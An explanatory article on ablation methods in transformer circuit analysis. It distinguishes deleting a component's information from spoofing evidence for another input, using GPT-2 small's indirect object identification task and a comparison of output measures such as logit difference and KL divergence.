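# Ablation in Transformer Circuit Analysis: Deleting a Component's Information versus Supplying Evidence for Another Input

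## What is replaced when part of a transformer is ablated

Ablation is a method for finding out which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. The experimenter runs the network on an input, replaces the output of one part with other numbers, lets the rest of the run continue as usual, and compares the result with that of an ordinary run. The word comes from medicine, where it means the removal of tissue. It is slightly misleading for neural networks, because the part's output is replaced rather than removed.

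Ablation is a standard method in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. Much of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A *component* of a transformer is any part whose output an experimenter can overwrite: an attention head, an MLP block, a single neuron, a direction, or a connection between two parts. Its *activation* is the value it produces on a given input, and the *replacement value* is what the experimenter writes in its place.

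### From tokens to probabilities

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses the example prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues it with "John".

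The model first turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position. From there on it keeps a running total at each position, the *residual stream*. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each layer adds to the total twice. Its 12 attention heads go first, each adding a vector. Then the layer's MLP block (a small feed-forward network; the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) takes the new total as input and adds one more vector:

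r_after = r_before + h_0 + h_1 + … + h_11 + m

Here r is the residual stream at one position, the h terms are the head outputs and m is the output of the MLP block. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream does no processing itself, and all layers communicate through it. After 12 layers, the vector at any position is therefore a sum of 157 vectors: the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

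MLP blocks work on each position separately, so only attention heads can move information between positions. A head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens, takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from the residual streams at those tokens, and adds the result to the stream at the current token. For the model to predict "John" after the final "to", some head or chain of heads has to bring the name there from the fourth word of the sentence.

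At the end, the model rescales the residual stream at the last token and multiplies it by a matrix to get one raw score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The difference between two logits therefore determines the ratio of their probabilities. If the logit for "John" is 3.56 higher than the logit for "Mary", "John" is about 35 times as probable.

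### The running example: indirect object identification

The prompt about Mary and John comes from indirect object identification (IOI), a task that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced for studying GPT-2 small. Each prompt names two people, repeats one of them as the giver of something, and stops where the receiver's name should come. To find the answer, list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one left over. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them at random from 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. Every filler is a single token, so any two prompts from the same template line up position by position, which makes it easy to copy activations from one to the other. The prompts together form the *task distribution*, the set over which an experimenter averages results.

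On this task, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, with an average lead of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model, presumably because the right name had to beat every other token in the vocabulary, not just the other name.

Wang and colleagues also found direct evidence that repetition drives the answer. When they inserted a sentence that mentions the receiver a second time ("John had a good day", in the running example), the share of prompts on which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When they inserted an extra mention of the giver instead, as a control, the share was 0.4%.

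The *clean input* is the prompt whose answer the experimenter wants to explain. Many experiments pair it with a *counterfactual input*, a similar prompt in which the fact that decides the answer is different or absent. For IOI, the usual counterfactuals are ABC prompts, which fill the same template with three unrelated names. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". A name should still come next, but no name repeats, so nothing in the sentence determines who gets the flowers. An ABC counterfactual for the running example would be "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave the apple to".

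An experimenter can also change the deciding fact without removing it. If John does the giving in the second clause, the opening names stay in the same order but the right answer becomes "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several IOI variants of this kind and stress that each one traces only the property that differs between the two prompts. A component that detects that a name comes next would behave the same way on all the prompts above, so copying its activation from one to another would show no effect, even if the model depends on it heavily.

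### Why a component has no off state

Leaving one head's term out of the sum, to see how the model does without it, is the same as adding a vector of zeros. The later components take the resulting total as input like any other and multiply its 768 numbers by fixed weights. No setting of those numbers is reserved to indicate that the head supplied no information. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) makes the general point that no output value means "nothing" to a transformer, so whoever ablates a component has to replace its output with some other value.

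*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zeros for its main experiments but acknowledges that there is no reason to expect zero to be a component's natural resting state. If it were, writing zero would do little harm. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may rely on an earlier one's average output as a constant offset, which a zero would remove. Suppose a head's output along some direction always lies between 4 and 6, and a later neuron stays inactive for anything in that range. Writing zero might activate the neuron, even though the head's small variation along that direction carried no information to the neuron.

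Training with dropout, which sets random parts of a network to zero, could give components an off state, because it trains later components to treat zero as a sign that information is absent. Li and Janson see two drawbacks. Retraining changes the model that the experimenter set out to explain, and dropout encourages redundant computation across many components, which makes behaviour harder to locate. For an existing model, the experimenter has to choose a value to replace the component's activation. Common choices are zero, the component's average activation over many prompts, its activation on some other prompt, and a constant found by an optimiser.

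### One ablated run, step by step

Li and Janson write M(x) for the model's output on input x, and A(x) for the activation of component A on that input. M_A(x, a) is the model's output when it runs on x with A set to a. The prompt and trained weights stay the same. Setting A to its own activation on x changes nothing, so M_A(x, A(x)) = M(x). Each ablation method is a rule for choosing a.

Let x be the Mary-and-John prompt and x′ its ABC partner with Alice, Bob and Carol. For A, take the output at the last token of the head that Wang and colleagues label 9.9, meaning layer 9, head 9, with both counts starting from zero. On IOI prompts this head attends strongly to the receiver's name and copies it towards the output. An experimenter who uses the ABC prompt as the source of the replacement value proceeds as follows:

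1. Run the model on x′ and save the output of head 9.9 at the last token. This vector is a.
2. Start a run on x. Layers 0 to 8 compute exactly what they would in an ordinary run, and so do the other eleven heads of layer 9, which work in parallel with head 9.9.
3. When head 9.9 produces A(x) at the last token, discard that vector and add a to the residual stream instead.
4. Let everything later compute from the altered stream: the MLP block of layer 9, then the heads and MLP blocks of layers 10 and 11.
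5. Convert the final vector into logits and probabilities. The result is M_A(x, a), ready for comparison with M(x).

This takes three runs, including the ordinary run on x, as does the two-prompt procedure that *PatchLens* (2026) explains for non-experts. Using zero as the replacement value would require no run on x′.

Because the residual stream is a sum, the effect on the final vector splits into two parts:

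ablated final vector = clean final vector + [a − A(x)] + [changes in the outputs of later components]

The experimenter controls only the first bracket. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) point out in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that in all such experiments, the experimenter sets the value at one site and the network determines the values at later sites. The later changes may add to the first change or cancel part of it, and the final logits reflect both. To separate the two effects, the experimenter must also hold later components at their clean activations.

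A head produces a separate output at every token position, so in step 3 the experimenter must also choose whether to overwrite all of these outputs or only some. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies on six settings, including this one, the kind of component and the replacement value, and no two studies made the same choice on all six. Experimenters can also choose where in the head to intervene. Li and Janson overwrite the output before the head's last matrix expands it to 768 numbers, so that the replacement value can change the residual stream only in directions the head can write to.

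### Replacing an output everywhere or on one connection

In the run above, every later component receives the altered total. This is called node replacement because the components are nodes in a graph and the connections between them are edges. Edge replacement changes A's contribution to only one later component, B. The experimenter subtracts A(x) from B's copy of the residual stream and adds a. Other components receive the stream without that edit, though components after B still receive any resulting change in B's output. Replacing A(x) with the same a on every outgoing edge is equivalent to node replacement.

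An attention head takes three inputs from the residual stream, so an earlier component has three connections to it. The head uses the first input to compute a query for the current position and the second to compute a key for each position it might attend to. The match between the query and the keys sets the attention weights. The head uses the third input to compute the values, which are the content it copies. Altering only the query input tests whether the earlier component affects where the head attends, without changing the values.

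Heimersheim and Nanda describe a case where it matters whether a component's output is replaced everywhere or only on one connection. Suppose that replacing component A changes the answer, and so does replacing a later component, B. A might affect the answer only through B, or A might feed the output directly while B reads A and boosts or dampens the signal. Node replacement can't distinguish these two arrangements. Replacing A only on its direct connection to the output can, because in the first arrangement that connection carries nothing relevant and the answer doesn't change.

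Wang and colleagues used a method closely related to edge replacement, which they called path patching. They replaced one head's output with its activation on an ABC prompt, held every other head at its clean activation, let the MLP blocks in between recompute, and recorded the resulting input to a chosen receiver. A "direct" path in their sense can therefore pass through MLP blocks but not through another head. In a final run, they gave the receiver this altered input and recomputed everything after it. They used this method to trace the task backwards from the logits to head 9.9 and similar heads, and then to four heads in layers 7 and 8 that act on those heads' queries.

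Such tracing ends in a *circuit*, a subset of components and connections that researchers propose as the part of the model that performs the task. For IOI, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automated the search with ACDC, which replaces activations on one connection at a time and prunes the connections whose replacement barely changes the output measure. To test a finished circuit, researchers commonly ablate everything outside it and check whether the model still produces the answer. The residual stream then contains a replacement value for every component left out, so the circuit's score depends on those values as well as on the circuit itself.

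Replacing the output of head 9.9 in the running example takes away its support for "John" and very likely adds support for "Alice" or "Bob", since the head copies whichever name it attends to. If the model's answer changes, the cause could be the missing information, which Li and Janson call deletion, or the false information the replacement put in, which they call spoofing.

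## Two ways a replacement value changes the answer

*Deletion* is the loss of information that the model used to tell one input from another. Later components used A(x) to compute the original answer, and a replacement value unrelated to x doesn't provide the information they need. *Spoofing* is harm caused by the content of the replacement value. Li and Janson divide it into two cases. The replacement may be evidence for another input x′, so that the model treats x as if it were x′. Or there may be a *contradiction* between the replacement and what the untouched components carry about x, so that the model handles x in a way it never handled any training input.

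Li and Janson distinguish deletion from spoofing because they want to use ablation to find out how well the model could have done on the task without the component. Deletion is relevant to that question, but spoofing is not, because a model without the component would not receive a misleading value in its place.

### Missing, reversed and conflicting signals in the same four heads

An experiment by Wang and colleagues produced all of these effects at one site. The four heads in layers 7 and 8 that act on the queries of head 9.9 are called S-Inhibition heads, where S is the subject, here the giver. They steer the attention of later heads away from the giver's name and so toward the receiver's. Their output contains a token signal, which identifies the repeated name (Mary in the running example), and a position signal, which identifies where that name first occurred.

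Wang and colleagues built source prompts that kept or reversed each signal, or replaced the token signal with one about an unrelated name. They copied the outputs of all four heads from each source prompt into a run on the original prompt, and measured how much the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the wrong one. The table applies their transformations to the running example.

| Source prompt for the four heads | Token signal | Position signal | Average lead of the right name |
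|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John …, Mary gave … (unchanged) | original | original | 3.55 |
| When Alice and Bob …, Alice gave … | unrelated | original | 2.45 |
| When John and Mary …, John gave … | reversed | original | 1.77 |
| When John and Mary …, Mary gave … | original | reversed | −0.99 |
| When Alice and Bob …, Bob gave … | unrelated | reversed | −1.96 |
| When Mary and John …, John gave … | reversed | reversed | −3.16 |

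Copying from the prompt in which Alice gives is close to pure deletion. A signal to avoid Alice matches neither name in the original prompt, so the later heads lose the token signal and are left with only the position signal. This lowers the lead by 1.10, compared with 1.78 when the token signal is reversed so that it steers attention away from John.

When both signals come from the prompt in which John gives, the model treats x as x′. The four heads supply what they would if John were the giver, and the output favors "Mary" by 3.16, almost as strongly as it favored "John" before.

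The output copied from the prompt "When John and Mary …, Mary gave …" marks Mary as the repeated name and the second name slot as the place where she first appeared, but John is in that slot in the original prompt. No IOI prompt that opens with "When Mary and John" could produce this pair of signals. The model slightly favours the wrong name. Wang and colleagues found that a simple sum fits all six results with an average error of 7% of the ordinary lead. The sum adds 2.31 for the position signal and 0.99 for the token signal, with the sign flipped for a reversed signal and zero for an unrelated one. Here the conflicting signals partly cancel, and the stronger one determines which name the model favours. The averages give no sign that the model's later computation broke down.

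### Contradictions and unnatural internal states

Li and Janson worry that later activations may even become incoherent, because training never exposed the later layers to such conflicts and nothing ensures that they respond reasonably. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues (2025) showed that several common interventions push activations away from the values a model naturally produces. Some of these shifts are harmless, but others activate hidden pathways and trigger behaviour that is dormant in ordinary runs. By their analysis, any shift that affects later layers is potentially harmful.

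The harm may not show up as a wrong answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes interventions that produce the behaviour the experimenter expected, but through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. An experimenter who looks only at the output would count this as a success. Grant and colleagues left open how to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. The later paper points out that this is hard partly because nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeeded for the right reason.

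Li and Janson argue against judging a replacement value only by whether it creates an unnatural state. The activations in a network nearly determine one another, and one neuron's value can usually be recovered almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer. Changing almost any single component therefore creates a combination of activations that no input produces. This combination does no harm if later components respond to the replacement as they would have responded to A(x). False evidence can also do its full damage without creating an unnatural state, as in the example Li and Janson use to distinguish false evidence from deletion.

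### A classifier with two inputs

One example is a classifier that receives only two inputs, x and x′, and relies entirely on component A to choose between two labels. Its outputs are M(x) = (1, 0) and M(x′) = (0, 1). If the information in A were gone and the model responded sensibly, it would output (0.5, 0.5). If an experimenter instead writes A(x′) into a run on x, the model outputs (0, 1) and is certain of the wrong label. Its internal state is then the same as in a normal run on x′.

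The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For an original prediction p and an ablated prediction q, it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise. The even split costs 1 × log(1/0.5) = log 2, or about 0.693 nats. (Li and Janson print this loss as log 0.5, which is the same number with a minus sign and can't be a KL divergence.) Writing in A(x′) costs infinitely much, because the ablated model gives zero probability to an answer that the original model considered certain.

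Real models are rarely that certain, so it helps to repeat the calculation with M(x) = (0.99, 0.01) and M(x′) = (0.01, 0.99):

- An even split costs 0.99 log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.5), or about 0.64 nats.
- Always writing in the activation from the other input costs 0.99 log 99 + 0.01 log(1/99), or about 4.50 nats.
- Writing in the activation from an input drawn at random costs nothing when the draw happens to match and 4.50 nats when it doesn't. With equal chances, the average is about 2.25 nats.

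The random draw and the even split both remove all the information in A, but the random draw has three and a half times the effect. Of its 2.25 nats, 0.64 come from the missing information and 1.61 from spoofing. These figures depend on the measure, and an average of logit differences would be the same for both.

Spoofing can also change an answer when deletion would not. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for an idealised one-block model in which several components carry the same evidence. In the paper's example, the score must move by 1 to change the decision, and removing any one component moves it by only ½ because the others still support the answer. Replacing one component's value with its value from an input with the opposite answer flips the decision, however many of the others are left intact. The paper removes components by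 editing weights rather than replacing activations, but the same reasoning applies to ablation. If a second component in the two-input classifier held a copy of the information in A, deleting A's copy might leave the answer unchanged, while writing in A(x′) would give the classifier conflicting evidence.

### The least that missing information can cost

The even split was the best response in the two-input case, and the same argument holds in general. Let X be an input drawn at random from the task distribution and p_X the model's original prediction on it. Suppose the answer depends entirely on A. Once the information in A is gone, the model must give the same prediction q for every input. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) derives the best q for models that lose some of their input features, and the same algebra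 applies to internal components.

The derivation uses the entropy of a prediction, H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), which measures how uncertain it is. Write p̄ for the average of the predictions p_X over all inputs, and E for an average over inputs. Then

E[D(p_X‖q)] = −Σ p̄(y) log q(y) − E[H(p_X)]

= D(p̄‖q) + H(p̄) − E[H(p_X)]

Only D(p̄‖q) depends on q, and it reaches its minimum of zero when q equals p̄. The best single prediction is therefore p̄, the average of the model's original predictions, and the remaining loss is H(p̄) − E[H(p_X)].

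This remainder is the *mutual information* between the input and the answer, the amount by which knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the model's answer. In the softened example, p̄ is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.693 nats, and each original prediction has an entropy of 0.056 nats. The difference is the 0.64 nats found above. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that the result holds even if the model is inaccurate, as long as "the answer" means one sampled from the model's own predictions. Interpreting the remainder as information about the true label requires assuming that the model is optimal.

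If the other components still supply some information R about the input, the best prediction is the average over all inputs that share R. The increase in loss is then the mutual information between input and answer given R. Take an idealised IOI model that always puts all its probability on the receiver, with names drawn evenly from a list of 100. With no information about the prompt, it would have to spread its probability over all 100 names, and its loss would rise by log 100, or about 4.61 nats. If it were missing only which name repeats, it could still split its probability between Mary and John, and its loss would rise by about 0.69 nats.

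The formula gives a meaningful lower limit only if R is restricted to information that the model's later layers can use. When an experimenter ablates head 9.9, the embeddings of all the prompt's tokens are still in the residual streams. A reader with unlimited skill could work out the answer from those embeddings, so if R included everything in the residual streams, deleting any head's output would lose no information about the answer.

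### Why a fixed model may be unable to hedge

Because the later layers have fixed weights, there may be no value of A that makes them output the average prediction. Li and Janson acknowledge that if a component normally conveys strong and exact information about the input, there may be no value that represents uncertainty over a range of inputs.

For example, suppose A outputs a single number, which is −1, 0 or 1 on three equally common inputs. The model gives each input's own answer a probability of 0.98 and each of the other two answers 0.01. After deletion, the ideal prediction is an even three-way split, whose average KL divergence from the original predictions is 0.99 nats. But as the number rises from −1 to 1, the model's most likely answer changes from the first to the second and then to the third, and no value makes all three equally likely. The average output is 0, which the model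 treats as the input with the middle answer, so replacing A's output with the average gives a divergence of 2.96 nats. A value on the border between two neighbouring answers gives each of them a probability of 0.495 and lowers the divergence to 1.89 nats. That is still almost twice the ideal, because the value is evidence against the third input.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) raises the same problem for a language model that checks its own answers. It argues that averaging the activations for "correct" and "incorrect" doesn't produce an activation for middling confidence, just as averaging the word vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" doesn't produce "mediocre". This is an argument by analogy, and some components may behave better. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied one or two neurons in each of four language models. Together,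 these neurons carry just over half of the model's verdict on whether a statement is true. They moved the neurons step by step from their value on one statement to their value on a paired statement with the opposite verdict, and the contributions of most of the later units they examined changed almost linearly. At the midpoint, both statements receive the same value, so the neuron no longer separates them. A hedge between two answers may thus be fairly easy to find when a single number encodes them, but a hedge among a hundred names requires much more of the later layers.

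Training could teach a model to hedge when inputs are missing, and *Explaining by Removing* lists several ways to do this. Developers can hide some inputs during training, much as dropout does. They can also train a second model to match the first one's predictions from partial inputs, or train a separate model for every subset of inputs. If the training succeeds perfectly, each method yields the average prediction. The last method is infeasible for components, because the 156 heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small form more than 10^46 subsets. All three methods also replace the model under study with a different one. A new model that predicts well from partial information shows that the information suffices for the task, but not what GPT-2 small does when the rest is missing.

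An experimenter can get the hedged prediction without retraining by running the model with many replacement values and averaging the predictions before scoring them. In the two-input classifier, this gives (0.5, 0.5) and raises the loss by 0.64 nats, whereas scoring each run and then averaging the scores raises it by 2.25. But the averaging happens outside the model, which still assigns high probability to one label in every run, and that label is wrong half the time.

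### Total and partial ablation

Li and Janson call an ablation *total* if the replacement value is statistically independent of the input, and *partial* if it can depend on the input. Writing in zeros or an average is total because the value is the same for every prompt. Writing in the activation from another prompt is also total if the experimenter draws that prompt independently of the original. Adding random noise to A(x) is partial because the sum still varies with x. Copying an activation from an ABC partner is also partial because it may carry information about the template, place and object that the two prompts share.

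If the replacement value is independent of the input, seeing that value alone doesn't help anyone guess the input. The replacement therefore removes from A all the information that distinguished this prompt from others in the task distribution. Other components may still hold copies of that information.

A replacement value that carries no information about the current input can still push the model toward the answer for a different input. Always writing A(x′) into the softened two-input classifier is a total ablation, because the value is constant. This adds no loss when the input is x′ and 4.50 nats when it is x, for an average of 2.25 nats, the same as the random draw. A constant that made the classifier split its probability evenly between the two answers would also be independent of the input, but would add only 0.64 nats. Li and Janson prove that some constant always gives a loss at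 least as low as any other total ablation, and they attribute any loss above that minimum to spoofing.

Partial ablation can cause a higher loss than ablation that deletes more information. In Li and Janson's experiments on circuits, replacing activations with those from counterfactual prompts removed less information than replacing them with well-chosen constants, but caused a higher loss. They take this as evidence that most of the loss comes from spoofing, in which the replacement value supplies evidence for another input.

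Whether a replacement value is independent of the input also depends on which prompts make up the task distribution. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so a replacement value can convey that a name repeats and still be independent of which IOI prompt the model receives. An average over IOI prompts would have preserved this information, which the model needs for the task, so Wang and colleagues averaged over ABC prompts instead.

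## How the output measure records missing and false information

An ablated run produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To compare components, an experimenter reduces these probabilities to one score per prompt and then averages the scores. Either step can hide whether the model lost information or received false information.

### Four measures on the two-input classifier

Let r be the right answer, w a chosen wrong answer and ℓ(y) the ablated model's logit for answer y. Four measures are common:

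- The *logit difference* is ℓ(r) − ℓ(w).
- The *probability of the right answer* is q(r) = exp ℓ(r) / Σ exp ℓ(y), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.
- *Accuracy* is the share of prompts on which r has the highest probability.
- The *KL divergence* D(p‖q) compares the whole ablated prediction q with the original prediction p, so it doesn't require a right answer.

In the softened two-input classifier, the original prediction on x is (0.99, 0.01), with a logit difference of log 99, or about 4.6. The table compares a model whose prediction is uncertain, one that receives the activation from x′, and one that receives the activation from either x or x′, chosen at random.

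| Run on x | Logit difference | Probability of right answer | Accuracy | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.6 | 0.99 | 100% | 0 |
| Hedge | 0 | 0.50 | 50% (a tie) | 0.64 |
| Activation from x′ | −4.6 | 0.01 | 0% | 4.50 |
| Random draw (average) | 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 2.25 |

The hedge and the random draw get the same average on three of the four measures. For probability, this holds in general, because the average of q(r) over many runs is the probability that the averaged prediction gives to r. That average is the same whether the model hedges or switches between confident answers in the same proportions.

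KL divergence separates the two cases because it rises faster the further the logit difference falls. The drop from 4.6 to 0 adds 0.64 nats, and the drop from 0 to −4.6 adds another 3.86. The logarithm of the right answer's probability behaves similarly, averaging −0.69 for the hedge and −2.31 for the random draw.

An experimenter can still distinguish the cases by plotting the logit difference for every run. All the runs are at 0 with the hedge, while half are at 4.6 and half at −4.6 with the random draw. On a real task the values would be more scattered, because the other components support the answer more strongly on some prompts than on others.

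### Averaging the predictions or the losses

Averaging the random draw's predictions before scoring them gives the hedge's 0.64 nats instead of 2.25. To see why, let q₁, q₂ and so on be the predictions from runs on one prompt with different replacement values, and let q̄ be their average. Then

mean of D(p‖qᵢ) − D(p‖q̄) = Σ p(y) [log q̄(y) − mean of log qᵢ(y)]

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so averaging the predictions before taking the logarithm never raises the loss. In the classifier, q̄ gives each answer 0.5, whose logarithm is −0.69. The logarithms of 0.99 and 0.01 average −2.31. The bracketed term is therefore 1.61 for both answers, which is the difference between 2.25 and 0.64.

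Li and Janson define the *ablation loss gap* as the mean KL divergence between the original and ablated predictions, taken over prompts and any randomness in the replacement. Computing the losses before averaging is the right order for measuring harm. Comparing the result with the loss of the prediction averaged over replacements is still informative, because a large difference means that different replacement values push the model towards different answers.

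Averaging predictions over different prompts is a worse mistake. Suppose an experimenter writes A(x′) into the run on x and A(x) into the run on x′, and both answers flip. The average prediction over the two inputs is (0.5, 0.5) before and after, so the KL divergence between the averages is zero.

When losses are averaged, one infinite value makes the whole average infinite, and a probability of exactly zero can produce such a value. In theory the softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, but Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that rounding produced exact zeros in Pythia-160M, a small language model. They reported differences in logits and probabilities instead, though their experiments with KL divergence led to qualitatively similar conclusions.

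### Outputs that favour neither answer

A logit difference depends only on the two tokens being compared. Suppose an ablation makes all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary equally probable. The logit difference between "John" and "Mary" is then 0, the same as when the model assigns each name a probability of 0.5. If the original prediction was 0.99 for "John" and 0.01 for "Mary", the KL divergence is about 10.8 nats when all tokens are equally probable and 0.64 nats when the probability is split evenly between the two names.

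Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such damage can look like an improvement. When an experimenter restores clean activations in a counterfactual run, the output usually favours the wrong answer at first. Anything that flattens this output lowers the wrong answer's probability and raises the logit difference, even if it does not restore the right answer. They advise checking the individual answers too.

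*Test, then Route* (2026), which studies how language models follow conditional rules in a prompt, counts a change of answer only if the two candidate answers together have a probability of at least 0.30. This threshold excludes outputs in which both answers have become improbable, but it still admits outputs that put up to 70% of the probability on other answers.

The logit difference ignores tokens other than the two names being compared, which can also be an advantage. A head that raises the logits of all names equally helps GPT-2 small output some name, but doesn't help it choose between John and Mary. Ablating that head leaves the logit difference unchanged but may produce a large KL divergence. An experimenter who wants to explain only the choice between the two names therefore has good reason to use the logit difference.

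### Floors, ceilings and thresholds

Probability is hard to use for comparing components because the same contribution to the logit difference can change it by different amounts, depending on the starting probability. With two possible answers, adding 2 to the logit difference raises a probability of 0.27 to 0.73, but raises 0.99 only to 0.999.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed that the choice of output measure can hide a component. They ran GPT-2 small on IOI prompts in which the receiver's name replaced the giver's in the second clause, and restored one head's clean activation at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. Of 13 heads in the known circuit, they detected seven using logit difference and six using probability.

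The probability measure did not detect head 11.10, which lowers the logit of the right name. In the altered runs that name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. Restoring head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, less than the detection threshold of 0.027. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with three unrelated ones, the right name's starting probability was 0.0005. The probability measure then detected neither of the two heads known to lower that name's logit, while logit difference could still detect both.

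The choice of measure also changed where GPT-2 XL, a larger model, appeared to recall facts. Zhang and Nanda restored the outputs of MLP blocks and added up the effects at each token of the subject's name. The total at the last token was 4.33 times that at the middle tokens when they measured probability, and 1.22 times when they measured logit difference. They recommended logit difference, considered KL divergence reasonable for finding circuits, and advised against probability.

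They restored clean activations in their experiments, whereas ablation replaces them, and they left the comparison of the two directions to later work. Ablation has the same problem when the probability is near 1. If the right answer starts at 0.99, ablating a component that works against it can raise its probability by at most 0.01.

Accuracy discards even more information. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) measured GPT-2 small's accuracy at 0.0% on an arithmetic task, where no ablation can lower it, and at 99.5% on a copying task, where a model can become much less confident without changing its answer. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that in larger models, ablating candidate circuits reduced the right answer's lead but left accuracy essentially unchanged, both in OLMoE on IOI and in OLMo on a year-comparison task.

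Other tests suggest that the choice of measure matters only in some settings. On IOI, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that fast approximate methods produced much less faithful circuits than full activation patching when judged by logit difference, but not when judged by KL divergence. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Weight Patching* (2026) found nearly the same important components with KL divergence as with a measure of similarity between internal activations, though its detailed comparison covers only one task.

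*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It scored one circuit with three measures while varying how often it swapped activations. At swap rates up to 0.2, all the scores lay between 0.94 and 0.99, with overlapping confidence ranges. At 0.5, the accuracy-based measure gave 0.674 and the one based on KL divergence gave 0.578, and their ranges no longer overlapped. Mild interventions leave most predictions close to the original, so all the measures show little change. The scores can differ more once an intervention starts changing answers, which is also when spoofing matters most.

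### The model's own predictions or the correct labels

Li and Janson's loss gap compares the ablated model's predictions with the original model's. An experimenter could instead compare them with the correct labels to study how well the model performs the task rather than how it reaches its predictions. A component's measured effect can be positive under one comparison and negative under the other.

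Take a component that works against the right answer, as head 11.10 does. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 with the component and 0.99 without it. If the label is always r, ablation lowers the label loss from −log 0.9 to −log 0.99, a gain of about 0.095 nats. Yet the KL divergence from the original prediction is

0.9 log(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.01) ≈ 0.14 nats

Ablation raises the logit difference from 2.2 to 4.6 and leaves accuracy unchanged. The logit difference shows which way the model moved, but KL divergence can't because it is never negative. The component was harmful when judged by the labels, though it contributed something to the model's own predictions that the ablated model now lacks.

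The restraint may also have been correct. If r is right only 90% of the time, ablating the component raises the expected label loss by the same 0.14 nats. Li and Janson give the general relation that average label loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence from the true distribution of answers to the model's prediction. The two targets therefore agree when the original model's predictions match that distribution.

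They prefer the model's predictions partly because these require fewer samples, since the model gives a probability for every possible continuation of a prompt and ordinary text supplies only one. But they acknowledge that GPT-2's predictions are a poor substitute for the truth, since larger models achieve a much lower loss. A larger model could supply better labels, but researchers studying the best available model would have no better one to use.

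Their main argument is that a circuit search that rewards correct labels can find a circuit that outperforms the full model on a task. Some of the model's components may reduce its performance on that task while improving it on others, and the search can discard them. The resulting circuit explains how the model could do the task, but omits part of what the model does. If the target is instead the model's own predictions, no circuit can achieve a lower loss than the full model.

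In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) treat finding components that help performance and reproducing the full model's behaviour as legitimate aims, and score them separately. They plot the logit difference for circuits of increasing size, scaled so that 0 is the model with everything ablated and 1 is the full model. The first score is the area under this curve, which increases when a circuit includes components that raise the logit difference. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which increases whether the circuit does better or worse than the full model. Leaving out heads like 11.10, which lower the logit difference, can therefore improve the first score but worsen the second.

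### Sign, spread and the answer that gained

A paper that reports KL divergence should therefore also report a signed measure. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) recommends checking first that every measure moves in the expected direction. It also recommends relying mainly on the right token's logit, which is more doubtful advice. In one ablation of Pythia 1B, that logit fell by 52.5 standard deviations while the loss rose by only 1.95. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, so a fall in one logit may partly reflect a shift common to all of them, which a logit difference removes.

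The measured effect also depends on how much the replacement changes the activation. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) compared rarely active directions from a learned dictionary of features with matched directions from a random dictionary. The learned directions had about 0.68 times the effect of the random ones in raw KL divergence, but 1.69 times the effect per unit of change to the activation.

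Studies should also report the spread around an average, preferably with prompts grouped by correct answer. Always writing A(x′) into the two-input classifier leaves the answer on x′ unchanged and flips the answer on x. The mean logit difference is 0, which could suggest that the classifier is undecided, but the separate values of 4.6 and −4.6 show that the constant favours one answer. Ahmad and colleagues found that grouping mattered in their study of true and false statements. Without a separate baseline for each kind of statement, their linear rule predicted new measurements in Mistral less accurately than a simple average would have.

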